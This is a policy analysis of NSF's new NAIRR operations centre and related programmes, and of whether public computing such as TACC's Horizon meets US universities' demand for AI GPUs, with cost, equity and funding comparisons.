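NSF's award for a permanent NAIRR operator became public on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the NAIRR Operations Center with TACC under a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement. Frank Würthwein, the supercomputer center's director, will lead the operations center.

The money pays for staff and services. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, asks the centre to build a single national web portal, support and train users, bring in data sets, set security requirements, and work with the companies and agencies that supply resources. The centre may run small supporting systems, but it may not use the award to buy or operate the computers researchers use, to do research, or to hold competitions that decide which resources NSF funds. The ban on competitions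 is sensible because San Diego and TACC both run machines whose funding depends on winning them.

OAC keeps control through an in-house programme office, which may include staff from other agencies. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and can renew the award for another five. Separately funded teams still run the pilot's daily operations while the centre plans how to take over that work.

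The centre receives $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought an operator would need. The task force was planning for a far larger resource, though, so a small office may be enough for the present one. The bigger gap is that the San Diego award includes nothing comparable to the task force's $2.25 billion for resources. NAIRR users will have to rely on machines that NSF funds through other programmes, including Horizon, and on whatever the partners choose to contribute.

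### Regional hubs and data systems

The operations centre will also coordinate with projects from three other NSF programmes, one of which could pay for more computing. In August 2026 NSF announced this programme, a competition for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs with a planned size of $100 million. Universities would join with state and local governments, companies and philanthropies to give researchers and students more access to computing. NSF had made no awards when it announced the competition.

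New York already has something similar in its Empire AI consortium, which opened in October 2024 with a large commitment from the state and help from donors. By March 2026 it had about 225 GPUs and had delivered 1.1 million GPU-hours to its members, according to slides in *Envisioning NAIRR State and Regional Hubs* (2026), from a workshop held by CASC, an association of academic computing centres. A single Maximize round at ACCESS gave out almost four times as many GPU-hours, but to the whole country.

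Few states have contributed money on New York's scale, and keeping a hub going may be harder than starting one. Before the workshop, CASC surveyed 103 people, about half of whom mainly worked in research computing. Of those who answered a question about obstacles to regional hubs, 48 per cent named funding, three times as many as named rivalry between institutions. Several complained of short grants that end before a hub can support itself. NSF's programme could have the same problem if states don't take over the costs.

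The other two programmes are for data. NSF says Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery is meant to make existing scientific data sets more useful. Integrated Data Systems and Services pays for ways to find, move and analyse large research data sets. NSF announced $83 million in awards in July 2026. Apon's slides describe awards of $10 million to $30 million for national systems, with smaller ones for planning or for expanding regional projects. The programme does not pay for permanent storage or for systems that serve only one field. It won't shorten the queue for GPUs, but it may make the NAIRR more useful, since many AI projects need good data as much as they need GPUs.

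The $83 million and the $35 million for the operations centre have been awarded, while the $100 million for hubs is still planned. The three total $218 million, about 8 per cent of the task force's estimate.

### The NAIRR's legal basis and the end of ACCESS

The NAIRR began without a law of its own. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would establish it permanently within NSF. The House science committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025, and it will lapse again if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NSF relied on the AI Action Plan in its call for an operator, and mentioned no authorising law in its September 2026 announcement of the centre. The act would make it harder for a future administration to close the programme, but Congress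 would still have to appropriate the money each year.

ACCESS has a more immediate deadline, 30 April 2027, when its awards end. By February 2026 its external advisory board had asked "What if the project ends and there is no next?", and the question was on the agenda for a meeting that month of the centres that supply the machines, according to ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026). According to ACCESS's *NSF ACO Meeting Agenda & Summary* (2026), NSF told the coordination office in June that it intended to fund the essential parts of ACCESS for another year, to the end of April 2028, while the work moves to a new operator. NSF had not yet announced who that would be. The coordination office's separate grant for NAIRR work ends sooner, in January 2027. NSF is also taking longer than before to approve extra funding, according to the same notes.

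NSF also asked the ACCESS teams to list the work they do for both ACCESS and the NAIRR that would be essential in the handover, so it may want one operator for both programmes. The San Diego centre is an obvious candidate, since NSF's call allows it to take on more duties if it performs well, and Stanzione has said it will help "create a single, coordinated service" for NSF's resources. A single operator would restore much of the central control that NSF gave up when it replaced XSEDE, and researchers would no longer have to work out which programme to ask for time on the same machine.

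## Does this meet universities' need for AI computing?

Merging ACCESS and the NAIRR would simplify applications without adding any GPUs. University researchers commonly complain that they have too few GPUs, but nobody has measured the shortfall well.

### How large is the shortage?

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared supercomputers at more than 50 US institutions with those of technology companies and the Department of Energy's laboratories. It estimated that computing capacity grew between 2020 and 2025 by about 18 per cent a year at universities, 43 per cent at the laboratories and 78 per cent in industry. At those rates, university capacity would slightly more than double in five years, while industry's would grow 18-fold.

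These rates are rough. The authors took their data from web pages, press releases and rankings. Some of their industrial figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, while the laboratory figures are for 64-bit, which exaggerates industry's lead. They write that the laboratories' speed doubled about every 18 months, which would be growth of 59 per cent a year, not 43. The survey covers only large systems at leading universities, and it measures what universities own, not what their researchers need.

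*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the replies of 50 researchers at 35 institutions worldwide to a questionnaire circulated in April 2024 on Twitter, on academic Slack channels and by word of mouth. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share about 10,000 H100s soon, more than twice the number of GPUs in Horizon.

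People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and 50 replies from several countries can't give a reliable figure for the United States. The survey is also out of date, because it came three months after the NAIRR pilot began and before DeltaAI and Vista opened. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited it in November 2026 as evidence of the computing resources academics have.

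Researchers who use the national machines can now do much more than the typical respondent could. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it takes to train several older models on hardware that universities might own. Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, took eight days on four H100s, or about 770 GPU-hours. A graduate student with the first half of an ACCESS Discover allocation could train it seven times on DeltaAI. The full allocation would be enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which needs about 6,100 GPU-hours.

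The evidence on whether supply meets demand is mixed. The average large project in ACCESS's September 2024 round received 90 per cent of the computing time it requested. But researchers may ask only for what they expect to get, in which case a high approval rate would hide some of the shortage. Route Fifty (2021) reported an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that demand at NSF and the Department of Energy was three times their capacity. The center wanted NSF to spend at least $500 million a year on supercomputing, twice OAC's entire current budget. NSF has opened several machines since then. Neither NSF nor TACC appears to publish a comparable ratio for the NAIRR or Frontera.

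TACC's machines are busy almost all the time, and Stanzione reports that users complain most often about waiting. Stanzione calculated that TACC would need 80,000 servers, costing $2 billion, to start every job immediately. That estimate is too high because it assumes every job runs for the full 48 hours allowed. Some queueing is a sign of good management, since a centre that never made anyone wait would have to leave expensive machines idle.

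The shortage is worse at smaller institutions. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities, known as R1s, had about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. R1s also have more researchers, so these shares don't show that reviewers favour them. But people at other institutions often lack a campus cluster to learn on and staff to help them apply. The shortage also affects teaching. Participants in the roundtables behind *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that even where a campus has a supercomputer, classes have to compete with researchers for it.

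### Could Horizon train a frontier model?

Suppose TACC gave all of Horizon's roughly 4,000 GPUs to one training run of 10^26 operations. Each GPU can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, half of TACC's rating for sparse arithmetic. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable figure for a large run.

- Speed: 4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second
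- Time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

Training at 8-bit precision could shorten the run to about 150 days. At 16-bit precision, the run would use 28 million GPU-hours, nearly seven times what ACCESS gave to 90 projects in its September 2024 round.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took much less than this to train. Outside estimates put the total at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which Horizon could in theory do in about two months.

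A university team would probably get a weaker model than a leading company could now train with the same number of operations, because better algorithms account for part of the growth in capabilities and companies keep many of theirs secret. The team would also need GPUs for the many experiments that precede the final training run. Horizon has to serve the whole country, and if TACC set aside a quarter of its GPUs for the run of 10^26 operations, the run would take more than three years.

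The Department of Energy is building on a larger scale. According to CASC (2026), the department's under secretary for science, Dario Gil, described two clusters of 10,000 GPUs each and a plan for 100,000 GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory at a March 2026 meeting of research computing centres. With chips like Horizon's, the 100,000-GPU system could finish the same run in about 12 days. Gil also said that universities lack AI supercomputing capacity and should work more closely with industry to get it.

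### Research that needs much less

Most academic AI research starts from a model that someone else trained. In evaluation, researchers give the model tasks and score the results. In interpretability, they run it and record or alter its internal activity to learn how it works. In fine-tuning, they train it a little further on a small, specialised dataset.

For each token (a word or part of a word), a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter when it reads the token and about six when it trains on it. The table applies these rules to a model with 70 billion parameters and compares the results with full training runs, using the same assumptions about Horizon's speed.

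| Task | Operations | GPU-hours on Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Read 10 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4 × 10^18 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tune it on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 12 |
| Train a new model with 10^24 operations | 10^24 | about 280,000 |
| Train a new model with 10^26 operations | 10^26 | about 28 million |

The first two figures are optimistic. A model generates text much less efficiently than it processes input, because it produces one token at a time, and testing an AI agent on long tasks can take a huge number of tokens. Memory is often a bigger obstacle than speed. The model in the table occupies 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one of Horizon's GPUs but not on a single A100 or standard H100. Fine-tuning all of its parameters would need several GPUs, although less demanding methods adjust only a small fraction of the parameters.

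In the 2024 survey, 70 to 80 per cent of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57 per cent for analysing models. Only 17 per cent trained language or vision models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. But these figures partly reflect what respondents could afford, and most of them wanted to run more expensive experiments.

### The National Academies' advice, 2016 and 2026

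In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, released *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study that NSF had requested. It concludes that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. OAC's flat budget and Horizon's memory bill are consistent with that conclusion.

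The study calls on NSF to form "whole-of-nation" partnerships with other agencies and with vendors, and to give cyberinfrastructure a higher standing within the agency. That could mean partly reversing the 2012 decision to move the office into the computer science directorate. It also advises NSF to focus on what students and researchers need most and can't get from their own institutions, which might be time on thousands of GPUs at once for those at a rich university, or eight GPUs and someone to explain how to use them for those at a small college.

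Four of the nine committee members, including the chair, Daniel Reed, also worked on the previous study, the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing Infrastructure* (2016). The Computing Community Consortium (2016) summarised the aims of that study's recommendations as follows: to keep the United States a leader in science, match computing to researchers' needs, help researchers keep up with changes in technology, and sustain the infrastructure. The new study puts more weight on partners outside NSF than the earlier one, which examined priorities and trade-offs in the computing that supports NSF's own science.

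In 2016, the committee complained that NSF's computers lasted only a few years, so the builders of telescopes and other long-lived facilities couldn't plan to rely on them. It wrote that this "must change" if shared computing was to support such projects. NSF has since moved partway in that direction, perhaps because of the complaint. The agency may now run Horizon's facility for up to ten years, but its ordinary machines still get only about five.

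The advice to work with vendors warrants some caution because vendors would profit from it. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member, Torsten Hoefler, has a conflict of interest as a consultant for Microsoft, and judged the conflict unavoidable. The disclosure is not evidence that Hoefler acted improperly, and as one of nine members, he could not have decided the recommendation alone.

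### Should public money narrow the gap with industry?

The best argument for trying to meet this need is that it would make universities more independent of AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough computing to test companies' claims and find risks without depending on the firms they are evaluating. Academics can also do careful experiments that companies have little reason to pay for. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, but controlled experiments three years later showed that the objective deserved less credit. With more GPUs, academics might have found the mistake sooner.

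Others doubt that more computing would produce much better research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found that papers that used more computing had more citations. The computing may have improved the work, but strong groups also find it easier to get GPUs. A later study of language-processing papers, however, is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's value, since an independent check on a company's safety claims may matter a great deal and be cited little.

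Cost is a more serious objection. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, and that Epoch AI, a research group, found no notable models from academia in 2024. At that rate, the computing used for training would grow about a hundredfold in the 34 months NSF allowed for building Horizon. But NSF's budget has shrunk slightly since 2024.

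NSF would therefore do better to aim for a level of capability than for a fixed share of industry's computing power. Academics need enough GPUs to study the best openly available models and to train medium-sized ones for controlled experiments. Horizon can support much of this work, but academics would still need a company's permission to look inside its closed model.

### Do donated credits entrench the donors?

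Amba Kak and Meredith Whittaker, two critics of the big technology companies, have argued that a national AI resource built on those companies' clouds would extend their power in the name of democratising AI. A student who learns on one company's cloud may keep using it, and a researcher who depends on a company's donated credits may hesitate to criticise it.

*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) matched the funding acknowledged in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 with the AI models those papers used. Papers that acknowledged cloud or AI credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on supercomputers were more likely to use open models, and to build on a model rather than use it unchanged.

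This fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove it. The study groups credits for renting cloud computers, which can run any open model, with credits for using a company's own AI models, which are often closed. Scientists who already wanted a closed model would naturally apply for the second kind. The study found no identifiable funding for 48 per cent of the papers, and it describes its results as associations, not effects.

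The NAIRR offers publicly funded machines alongside company services, and researchers who want to evaluate a closed model usually need access from its owner. The danger of relying on company donations grows if they replace public machines. NSF could reduce it by favouring donations of general-purpose computing over credits tied to one company's models, and by publishing how much of the NAIRR's computing comes from each donor.

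### Does AI hardware crowd out simulation?

Researchers who run simulations worry that NSF will give too much to AI. Chip makers now design their products mainly for low-precision arithmetic, but many simulations need 64-bit numbers. Horizon is weak evidence for this worry, since TACC spent 60 per cent of the hardware money on CPUs. AI researchers could complain that Horizon has too few GPUs.

So far AI has affected simulation more through prices. The cost of memory for Horizon's CPU nodes, which are intended for simulation, rose tenfold, probably largely because of demand from AI data centres.

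Stanzione expects AI to create more simulation work, because AI agents will design and launch simulations. The forecast is plausible, although TACC has an interest in it. If it is right, demand for 64-bit arithmetic will grow while chip makers give it less space on their chips. Emulation methods such as Ozaki's would then matter more, and NSF would have to keep buying CPUs for programs that emulation doesn't help.

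### Should NSF own machines or rent them?

Buying a server is usually much cheaper than renting one if it stays busy. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy in 2024, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At those prices, buying is cheaper if the server is in use more than about a third of the time, before counting staff and electricity. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimated that buying the hardware for its case study would cost about half as much as renting cloud GPUs, and recommended a shared, government-funded academic cloud.

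Stanzione, TACC's director, estimates that replacing the centre with commercial cloud services would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. TACC's research spending was a little over $100 million last year. His centre would lose the business, so he has an interest in the comparison. A federal agency could probably negotiate a discount, but it would have to be very large to match TACC's spending.

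Cloud customers can also use a new chip as soon as their provider has it, whereas Horizon's users waited through a long design process and months of cooling problems. Renting suits a group that needs 500 GPUs for a week and none for the rest of the year. NSF could sensibly own enough machines for steady demand and rent more for short peaks.

A third option is to build with a company. Gil told the CASC meeting that the Department of Energy was deploying its two 10,000-GPU clusters at record speed because AMD and cloud companies were investing alongside it. The Academies' advice also supports partnering with vendors. But a company that pays for part of a machine will usually want something in return, so NSF would have to protect researchers' share of computing time in the contract.

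### Could states, universities and philanthropists pay for more?

Philanthropies already fund academic computing. The largest recent example is a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for a machine called Garnet at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). The grant is larger than all the awards OAC made in fiscal 2025 combined. Garnet will use Blackwell GPUs at first and should open in mid-2027, according to NCSA (2026). At the price Stanzione quoted for a four-GPU server, 40 per cent of the grant would buy more GPUs than Horizon has.

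Garnet belongs to the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago. The institutions own and run the machines, so this funding is less likely than cloud credits to tie researchers to a vendor. But Garnet will serve researchers worldwide, with some time reserved for Illinois. A private donor also has no duty to pay for its successor.

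Universities also share costs. Shu and colleagues describe how the University of Florida pays for power, cooling and staff centrally and sells research groups five years of priority on a GPU for $1,200. In Massachusetts, six university members, including Harvard, MIT and the state university system, share a data centre that none could easily afford alone.

NSF's leaders welcome this kind of help. In September 2026 Brian Stone, then performing the duties of NSF director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in research. NSF's planned regional hubs would also bring in states and donors.

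Outside money tends to go to places that already have money. Roughly half the states qualify for EPSCoR, an NSF programme for places that receive little federal research funding. Allen and Taufer found that the median R1 university in those states spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. They also note that poorer institutions struggle to promise the matching funds that some grants require. If NSF chooses hubs partly by how much their states can contribute, it will add computing mostly in places that least need federal help.
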